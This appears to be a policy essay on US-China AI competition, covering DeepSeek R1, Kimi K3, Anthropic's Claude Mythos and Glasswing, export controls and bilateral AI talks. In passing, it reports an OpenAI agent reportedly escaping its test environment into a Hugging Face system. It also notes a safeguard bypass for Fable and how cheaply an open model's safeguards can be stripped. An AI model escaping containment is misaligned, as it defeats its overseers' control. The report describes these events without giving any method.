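R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI had already released one, called o1, so R1 did little to show that such models were possible. People were surprised that a little-known Chinese company had matched o1 so soon, apparently at a fraction of the cost, and was giving the result away. Within a week, they were comparing R1 with Sputnik. Spending and policy in the United States then changed quickly, but much of that change had begun before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek.

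### The last days of January 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1. Donald Trump takes office and revokes Joe Biden's executive order on AI |
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres |
| 23 January | Trump orders his advisers to write an AI action plan within 180 days |
| 26 January | The technology investor Marc Andreessen calls R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" |
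| 27 January | Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fall 17%. Trump calls R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" |

The fall wiped almost $600 billion off Nvidia's value, according to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI 'Arms Race' With China*. It came a week after the release, although specialists could test R1 from the first day. During that week, DeepSeek's free chatbot became the most popular app in the App Store. The evidence about R1's abilities changed little between the 20th and the 27th, but many more people were paying attention to it.

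Politicians responded to R1 in different ways. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, also spoke of a Sputnik moment and said it was why Congress needed to invest in AI. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said the country could not let such models endanger its security or exploit American technology. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order, which Sacks thought had held American companies back. Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so R1 cannot have been the reason.

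### What R1 showed and what people wrongly concluded

R1 performed about as well as o1. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, under a licence that let anyone download, alter and sell the model. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, met academics at a dinner that week who were excited by the news. They had ideas for new approaches but no money to test them, and hoped that DeepSeek's efficiency would let them compete again. Froman (2025) collects Mallaby's account and those of several colleagues in *DeepSeek*.

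The most commonly quoted cost for R1 was about $5.6 million. That figure was for V3, the general model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek published it in December 2024, after multiplying 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covered one training run and left out earlier research, failed experiments and the price of DeepSeek's own chips, so it was not comparable with an American laboratory's annual budget. Some analysts also suspected that DeepSeek had used more computing power than it admitted.

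However, the gain in efficiency was real. Sebastian Elbaum, another of Froman's colleagues, points to two methods. DeepSeek's engineers programmed their chips at a low level to get around slow data transfer, and they let the model improve through trial and error without human intervention. Elbaum thinks the shortage of advanced chips probably drove some of this work, since better hardware would have made the first method unnecessary.

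Many investors, including Nvidia's, concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. They assumed that cheaper AI would not create much new use. Suppose a new method cuts the chip time needed for a task to a tenth. If people then run five times as many tasks, demand for chips halves, but if they run 20 times as many, it doubles. Economists call the second result Jevons' paradox. In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the data analyst Yasir Atalan expected the paradox to apply to AI. The large spending plans that companies announced over the following weeks suggest that they expected this too.

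Others concluded that American export controls had failed. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a weakened chip that Nvidia could legally sell there until October 2023. R1 was therefore partly a product of earlier, looser rules. Rush Doshi, a China specialist who contributed to Froman's article, described two camps. One thought DeepSeek had a hidden supply of better chips and that controls would matter more as models needed more computing power. The other thought DeepSeek had innovated around the controls, evaded them or both, and that the controls were a mistake. Doshi thought it was too early to weaken the controls, because DeepSeek had almost certainly used loopholes that the government could close.

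Atalan also noted that three other Chinese laboratories announced models to rival o1 shortly before the Lunar New Year, and thought the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the releases. He gave no evidence beyond the timing, which would have been the same if the companies were hurrying to publish before a long holiday.

### What sped up and what was already under way

The table takes 27 January, when the alarm became general, as the dividing line.

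| Area | Before 27 January 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Company spending | Microsoft plans about $80 billion for its financial year, and Meta $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025 | Both keep their plans. In early February, Alphabet announces $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion |
| Regulation | Trump revokes Biden's order and commissions the action plan | The plan appears on 23 July |
| Chip exports | Biden's government issues a rule extending controls to most of the world | Trump's government restricts Nvidia's H20 chip in April, drops Biden's rule in May and relents on the H20 in July |
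| Open models | Meta publishes its models' weights, while OpenAI keeps its own closed | OpenAI promises a new open-source strategy and publishes two open models in August |

R1 probably had little effect on the spending totals, at least at first. Companies cannot plan tens of billions of dollars of construction in a week, and Stargate's backers had been preparing the project long before they announced it. It is more telling that none of these four companies cut its plans, although investors had just bet that the spending was unnecessary.

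The pace of releases is better evidence of escalation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "better models" and said the company would bring some releases forward. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly set up "war rooms" at Meta to deal with the new competitor. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had thought the United States was two to three years ahead, called R1 a turning point that required more American investment. Models of patent races predict this response when a leader learns that a follower is closer than it believed. They also suggest why the response was modest. American companies were already racing one another, so they had less room to speed up than a leader that had been taking its time.

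The *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 came from an order Trump signed four days before the market fell. Its main aims also fit what his government wanted anyway. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists these aims as removing regulatory barriers, speeding up the construction of data centres, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government. DeepSeek is more likely to have influenced the plan's support for open American models, because R1 had shown how quickly a free Chinese model could spread.

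The plan begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the declaration made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it shows how a government's response to a rival's success can weaken those arguing for caution in the rival country.

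Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that R1 made strict export controls more necessary. Nvidia called controls misguided, and David Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Trump's government moved between these positions during 2025, so R1 did not lead to a steady tightening of controls.

### Whether it was a Sputnik moment

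Atalan argued that R1 was not a Sputnik moment. DeepSeek depended on American-designed chips, and Chinese and American developers build on each other's published research, whereas Sputnik owed little to American expertise. AI developers also keep overtaking one another, so being first matters less than it did with the first satellite. Atalan still warned that the next Chinese breakthrough could become a Sputnik moment if the United States did not invest in AI infrastructure and revise its export controls.

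R1 was also fairly predictable. DeepSeek had released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024 and V3 in December. Amodei wrote in January that V3's cost was about what you would expect, given how quickly such models had been getting cheaper to build. On this view, investors and politicians were shocked more because they had not been following closely than because of R1 itself. Their reaction still matters. AlphaGo, too, may have changed the minds of Chinese ministers without surprising Chinese specialists.

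*Transformer* offers a less charitable reading, that technology companies promoted the idea of a race because it served them. It says American fear of losing such a race began with China's 2017 national AI plan, which Chinese officials had written partly in response to foreign strategies. That year, according to the *New Yorker*, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. Scale AI, which had a $249 million Defense Department contract, marked Trump's inauguration with a full-page newspaper advertisement declaring that America must win "the AI War".

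These arguments predate R1, but it gave companies a vivid new example to cite. In its advice on the action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used competition with China to support requests as varied as faster building of data centres and looser copyright rules. The companies disagreed about export controls, which Anthropic wanted to tighten and Nvidia wanted to loosen. The alarm over R1 also initially cost Nvidia's shareholders a fortune. *Transformer* discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and supported research groups that helped to shape Biden's export controls.

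The more serious objection is that the companies may have described the wrong race. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. R1 was good evidence that China had capable engineers, but much weaker evidence that its government was racing for AGI.

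On Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the United States reacted to DeepSeek by retreating, whereas under Eisenhower it expanded public science after Sputnik. Trump proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health's budget by nearly 40% and the National Science Foundation's by 56%, though Congress decides the budgets. Foreign scientists were also leaving or staying away. Tabarrok acknowledges that large technology companies spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, which exceeds the federal government's total.

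The contrast is partly due to who was paying. In 1957 the government paid for missiles and satellites, so alarm led to public spending. In 2025 private companies were paying for most AI development, and a comparison of federal budgets leaves out that spending. Tabarrok's point is stronger for basic research, which companies have less reason to fund. But the proposed cuts came out of Trump's wider conflict with universities, and there is little sign that DeepSeek caused them. They show that a government alarmed by a rival may still put other priorities first.

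### What an open release says about intentions

DeepSeek did not present R1 as a threat, whereas Khrushchev had deliberately linked Sputnik to missiles that could reach American cities. The company grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and a commercial release is weak evidence of a government's intentions. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, which let American competitors study it and copy what was useful.

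Chinese state media have since rejected the comparison to Sputnik. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) attributes it to a "Cold War mentality" and presents DeepSeek's work as part of a tradition of sharing benefits with all humanity. In *Beyond the "Sputnik Moment" mindset*, a column for the state news agency Xinhua, Shao (2026) compares healthy competition to a track race and urges China and the United States to stop using the phrase.

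The same media also celebrated R1 as a victory. Adam Segal, another contributor to Froman's article, quotes the state newspaper *China Daily* as calling it "a historic moment" that a Chinese model could surpass ChatGPT. National pride is compatible with peaceful intentions, but the reassuring columns in English should not change an American official's mind much either way, because a Chinese government that hoped to dominate AI would have as much reason to publish them as a peaceful one.

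### Kimi K3 and the threat of a crackdown

On 17 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which it claimed was the largest open-weight model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and came close to Anthropic's Fable (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). The release immediately reminded industry insiders of DeepSeek (CNA, *China's Moonshot AI chases 'DeepSeek moment' with much-hyped model*, 2026). Some analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks (Shen, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026).

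K3 revived the question of whether American companies were spending too much, but this time analysts expected demand for computing power to keep rising (Liu, 2026, *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*). The sharper dispute was about how Moonshot had built K3 and whether Americans should be allowed to use it.

Within a week Michael Kratsios, the White House science director and a former managing director of Scale AI, accused Moonshot of breaking American rules. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports his claims that the company had used Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips in Thailand, probably to train its models, and had distilled Fable, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. If he was right, K3 depended on American technology and was poor evidence that China could manage without it. But Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures, called K3 "a very good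 model" and said distillation could not explain its performance, according to China Daily's *Kimi K3 moment should prompt some to rethink AI's future* (2026).

Ball nevertheless wanted the government to create "regulatory risk" for Americans who used open Chinese models, without banning the models outright. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this, because K3 cost a fifth to a third as much to use as comparable American models. David Sacks, who in 2025 had cited R1 as a reason for deregulation, accused the leading closed laboratories of asking the government to eliminate their competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed a ban. *China Daily* quoted Sacks approvingly, since his complaint matched its own charge that the companies were disguising self-interest as national security.

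On 27 July Moonshot published K3's weights, after which no government could withdraw the model. It also released tools for running the model efficiently (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Thorbecke (2026), in *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*, argues that an American ban would leave everyone else free to use Chinese models, put American researchers at a disadvantage and set back talks with China on AI safety. When reports spread that the government was considering a crackdown, much of Silicon Valley rebelled. Thorbecke considers this a significant change from January 2025, when technology leaders mostly used Chinese progress to ask for help. By 2026 many American companies relied on Chinese models.

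The government had prepared a harsher response but was reluctant to use it. In 2025 a panel of American agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to obtain licences that are hard to get. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that the government had held back to avoid friction with Beijing, with which Trump was holding a series of summits. Diplomacy can therefore delay a response that officials have already prepared. Anyone who counted only published restrictions would have missed this one, which the agencies approved long before anything appeared in public.

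Li (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* that Chinese officials, state media and policy commentators treated the accusations against Moonshot as part of an American campaign to contain China's progress in open AI. Each government could thus take the other's conduct as evidence of hostility, although the dispute began with a product launch.

### Restrictions on chips

In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting American chips abroad. Foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify the final users, and sales of chips to Thailand, Malaysia and three other countries need additional licences (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using this route.

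K3 was probably one of several reasons for the rule. A Republican congressman had introduced a bill against remote access in 2025, well before K3. The week before the rule appeared, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers generally to preventing circumvention and does not mention Moonshot.

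The restrictions may slow Chinese companies down. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, missed its November target for a model of about three trillion parameters, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation. Both accounts come from anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

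But Zhipu also released a smaller model that month, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If that is true, scarcity may again have pushed Chinese engineers towards efficiency, as Elbaum thought it had with R1. Chip restrictions may therefore slow a rival but also push it to build models that need fewer chips.

### From falling behind to depending on a rival

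By November 2026 Congress was more alarmed about relying on Chinese technology than about losing the lead. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Moolenaar's committee published a joint report that compares open Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment. Congress received a warning about Huawei and another Chinese supplier, ZTE, in 2012, but small carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked. The government later spent $5 billion on a programme to replace it. The committees had opened their investigation in April, three months before K3, so K3 made an existing worry more urgent.

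US lawmakers have strong evidence that the use of Chinese AI models is widespread. Airbnb told them that customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months, though most of the others would be easier to replace. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, so sales figures would be a very poor measure of this dependence.

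The committees describe free distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote of creating lasting dependence through cheap exports. They also note that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If the committees are right, openness is no longer a sign of harmless intentions. But a company that wants customers would also start with low prices and raise them later. Both American firms also run the models in ways that limit Chinese control. Airbnb's copies, for example, run on servers in the United States. The committees accept that this makes it much less likely that user data will go directly to China.

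Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), says the committees wanted to know whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. American developers had yet to match the Chinese combination of price, performance and flexibility. Part of the proposed response to China's strategy is therefore to imitate it. Chinese experts cited in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) had already called the inquiry politically driven in August and warned that it would raise costs for American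 companies and consumers.

The committees' most serious evidence is about hacking. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing power could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards. Criminals can download the model too, so the danger does not depend on Chinese intentions. American officials did not have this reason for alarm when R1 appeared.

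## How China reacted to Claude Mythos

Chinese officials had been worrying about Claude Mythos Preview for months by the time American lawmakers compared a Chinese model with it in November 2026. Mythos, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, turned out to be unusually good at finding flaws in software. DeepSeek had let anyone download R1, whereas Anthropic described what Mythos could do but gave it only to organisations it chose, and left China out. Chinese observers learned that such a model existed but could not test it, use it to protect their own systems or train their models on its answers.

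### What Anthropic revealed and what it withheld

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws mostly without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

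A company that makes such a claim has to convince people without giving them the means of attack. Anthropic published details of some flaws that software makers had already fixed. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that hides a document's contents but lets the owner prove later that it existed. This partly avoids the trade-off Green and Long described, in which showing a secret capability makes it less useful.

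Anthropic meant the announcement to warn defenders, not to dissuade China from competing, and it expected other developers to reach the same level before long. But a reader in Beijing could easily find signs of rivalry in it. Anthropic listed China among the states behind cyberattacks, mentioned its talks with American officials about the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities", and wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". This political argument, unusual in a product launch, made the announcement look more like a deliberate display.

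Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, reported that the company was adding about 150 organisations to the project and that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

### The American order of June

Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees, so Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

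The letter gave no details, and accounts of the reason for the order differ. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but the company had seen the method reveal only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* describes the order as a response to a hacking incident linked to China. Both accounts could be true if hackers in China used the method, but neither shows that they did.

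The order changed little for Chinese users, because Anthropic did not officially offer them its models. It applied equally to British and Japanese customers, so it was weak evidence of hostility towards China in particular. But governments rarely force a company to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people, which made the order better evidence of what the American government thought the models could do. That gave any official in Beijing who had taken the April announcement for advertising a reason to reconsider. By October, Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access.

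### Programmers, analysts and security companies

*Claude Mythos*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, translates Chinese reactions from the first days after the announcement. Few observers loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos, even though some people in China call Claude the "anti-China AI" and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, supports export controls. Many Chinese programmers like Claude. A pseudonymous writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to hold the model back, arguing that people must know about a threat to prepare for it, but that releasing the model could cause a catastrophe.

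An anonymous security researcher joked that half the profession might as well jump into a river, then said more seriously that the flaws Anthropic had described would not empty anyone's payment account. But the researcher also said that the model reduced the skill an attacker needed, so it made sense to let large companies check their systems first.

A writer for Founder Park, a GeekPark outlet for entrepreneurs, was gloomier and imagined Amodei selling protection to companies that shared Anthropic's values. More seriously, the writer predicted that once leading developers stopped selling their best models, competitors would be unable to distil them or even find out how they work. This comes close to the discouragement effect, because the writer thought Anthropic had closed off the cheapest way to catch up. Anthropic at least partly reopened it when it began selling Fable, and American officials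 later accused the makers of Kimi K3 of distilling that model.

China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried more about defence. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws, but Chinese security firms received neither the model nor its findings. The analysts expected them to spend more on defence and take longer to fix flaws.

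This argument is only partly convincing, because the maintainers of open-source software publish their repairs and Chinese users can install them too. The disadvantage is greater for software that only China uses. Suppose a Chinese bank's systems contain 100 serious flaws, 60 in open-source programs and 40 in Chinese ones. If the Glasswing partners repair all 60 and the bank installs the repairs, 40 flaws remain. No partner will look for those on the bank's behalf, but an American intelligence agency with access to Mythos might look for them to exploit them.

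OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called this danger "one-way transparency". At a security conference in Beijing in June, Zhou likened Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon" but also said the United States had been "astute" to create Glasswing, according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. Quartz (2026) quotes his conclusion that a weapon this powerful "cannot be held only by others".

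Zhou also used the same speech to promote 360's products, one for finding flaws and one for automating defence, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026). The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that he put the best Chinese models 20% to 30% behind the best Western ones and argued that China could not wait for its models to catch up. In the meantime, 360 would combine weaker models with its own expertise and automated tools.

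The company claimed that its tool had found 3,432 flaws, but the government had confirmed only 105 of them, or about 3%, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* (2026). Many of the others may be real but unchecked, so the total is weak evidence of how the tool compares with Mythos. Like the American missile engineers after Sputnik, Zhou may have sincerely believed in a danger that also helped his business.

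### What officials said in private and in public

Officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and resented that Anthropic denied China even ordinary use of it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. A tool for finding flaws can be used for both defence and attack, so examining the model could not show whether the officials were right. They had some reason to doubt that the American government controlled Mythos, because the government had banned its own agencies from using Anthropic's tools and the company was challenging the ban in court.

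The officials were also drafting sanctions against American AI companies, to use if Washington acted first. Sanctions would do little harm to Anthropic, because it does not operate in China. All of this comes from anonymous sources who spoke before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, and Chinese officials may have wanted the Americans to know what they were preparing.

In public, Chinese leaders talked about keeping AI under control. In June, Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at the state planning commission, said China would manage the risks of AI and explore cooperation in overseeing it. In July, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes both as signs that the leadership took AI safety seriously, though neither quoted passage mentions Mythos.

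### Whether China sped up

360 was already using AI to find software flaws before Anthropic announced Mythos. Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reported on 24 April that the company had claimed close to 1,000 such discoveries in "recent months". SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reported that some of them came from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. 360 could hardly have done all that in the two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Mythos probably gave the company a better argument for this work.

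Chinese model developers were also already competing hard. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of Zhipu, predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. According to the American developer that the House committees cited, Zhipu's newest open model was about as good as Mythos Preview at building attack tools by September.

Zhipu would have kept improving its models whatever Anthropic had announced. Anthropic attributed some of Mythos's hacking skill to general progress in coding and reasoning rather than special training. If that is right, a rival that builds a better general model will gain much of the same skill without trying to. To dissuade China from developing the skill, the United States would have to persuade it to stop improving its models.

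China did not immediately restrict its own models. In July, four ChinaTalk writers estimated how likely China was to release a model as capable as Mythos freely, give it to selected organisations first, or keep it secret. Three thought a selective release at least as likely as either alternative, and the fourth thought secrecy most likely. Zhipu then released its model openly, perhaps partly because the government did not seem to check new models for hacking skills, as one of the writers had observed.

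Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese regulators might nevertheless restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports.

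The Chinese commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Mythos may have convinced officials that a model can be dangerous in foreign hands, or the American order in June may have given them a precedent for withholding one. They may also have just wanted to keep valuable technology at home. The main evidence that Mythos was the cause is the timing.

### Talks and restrictions in the same months

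The two governments moved towards talks while they were preparing new restrictions.

| 2026 | Cooperation | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| April | | Anthropic announces Mythos and leaves China out of Glasswing |
| May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold talks on AI | |
| June | | The United States bars all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| July | Plans for the talks become public | Chinese regulators consider limiting foreign access to China's best models |
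| September | The two governments agree on a regular dialogue and an incident channel | |
| October | | China proposes export controls on AI |
| November | Trump and Xi endorse "minimum guardrails" | The United States tightens its rules on renting chips abroad |

Fudan CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University, traces official US-China talks on AI to a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first round in Geneva the following May. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw those talks as one way of steadying the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States treated them as a specialised security channel. Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that, after the summit of May 2026, a Chinese spokesman said the two leading AI powers needed to work together.

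On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Each country would use it to tell the other about AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip controls out of the proposal.

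Four days later, before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). The summit still produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for incidents. Nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

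On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. On 19 November Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the warmth of the meeting at length.

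Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Trump spoke against strong regulation of AI. Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

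That agreement would do little to calm Chinese fears about Mythos, since a human could still command an attack that used the model. Bessent also said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Zhou Hongyi had made almost the same argument in June, with the countries reversed. As the security dilemma predicts, each side wanted a stronger model for protection and had reason to fear the other's.

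### How much of this Mythos caused

The timing suggests Mythos helped revive the dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks about five weeks after the announcement, and an incident channel makes more sense once AI can find and exploit flaws by itself. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* raised the possible connection in May. But its writer, who had joined unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, found the Chinese participants more interested in chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Both governments were also trying to preserve a trade truce, and talks on AI were convenient to add to the agenda.

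By September the two governments had other reasons to talk. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the summit followed growing public concern and the slowdowns that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had each announced that month. American officials also wanted to discuss Chinese companies' use of American models. Mythos may therefore have mattered more to the decision to talk in May than to what the governments agreed in September.

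Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media claimed Washington wanted talks because it feared China was winning. The claim flattered China, but a narrower gap can give the leading country more reason to negotiate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a mutual slowdown can last when two competitors are level and can observe each other. Tsinghua CISS was more critical of its own side, noting that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue and had left the United States to shape much of it.

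Mythos explains less of the competition. The November chip rule followed the Megaspeed affair, and the 2025 bill against remote access had already passed the House, according to Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The sanctions that Chinese officials were drafting had more to do with Kimi K3 than with Mythos. After Kimi K3's release, Bessent had threatened to punish Chinese developers who stole American technology, and China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" in reply.

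Mythos most clearly affected what Chinese officials and security companies feared. The visible changes in what China did mostly had other causes as well, though China may have reacted more strongly than the public record shows, because governments keep much of their work on cyberattacks secret. China's exclusion from American models also became something to negotiate over. By August, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* listed access to those models, alongside chip controls, among the issues the US-China dialogue needed to address.

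### The cryptography statement of December

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI revealed another capability and withheld even more about it. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, meant to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

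The statement does not show a foreign government how to break anything, but it is strong evidence that the weaknesses can be found. In the earlier example of a project that might be easy or hard, one team's success in the first year raised the chance that it was easy from 50% to 91%. A second team's independent success raises it to 99%. A real intelligence agency should be less certain, because the two companies may have used similar methods and nobody announces a failed search. Even so, any state with good mathematicians and capable models now has a better reason to look for the weaknesses. The companies could hardly have urged everyone to replace vulnerable cryptography without giving states that reason.

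In one respect this revelation leaves China less exposed than Mythos did. Organisations needed Anthropic's permission to benefit from Glasswing, but anyone who trusts the American government's approval can adopt the newer standards. But the American and British governments learned of the weaknesses before the public did, and a Chinese official who already feared one-way transparency could see this as more evidence of it. The United States could ease this suspicion by sending early warnings through the incident channel, but the details Chinese engineers need to protect their networks would also help Chinese spies break into networks elsewhere.

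## When showing strength led rivals to hold back

A government with a secret weapon has to decide how much to reveal, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026. Much of the case for showing strength comes from American defence researchers, who have studied this choice since the 1980s. They argue that a well-chosen revelation can make a rival more cautious, persuade it to give up on a weapon, or lead it to spend money harmlessly. The last outcome is an unusual form of restraint, because the rival may spend more than before.

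### When a secret is worth revealing

Unlike a new tank, the weapons and techniques that Green and Long (2017) examine in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* may stop working once the enemy learns about them, because they exploit a weakness the enemy can repair. A government can avoid that risk by claiming to have such a capability without showing it, but rivals may not believe the claim.

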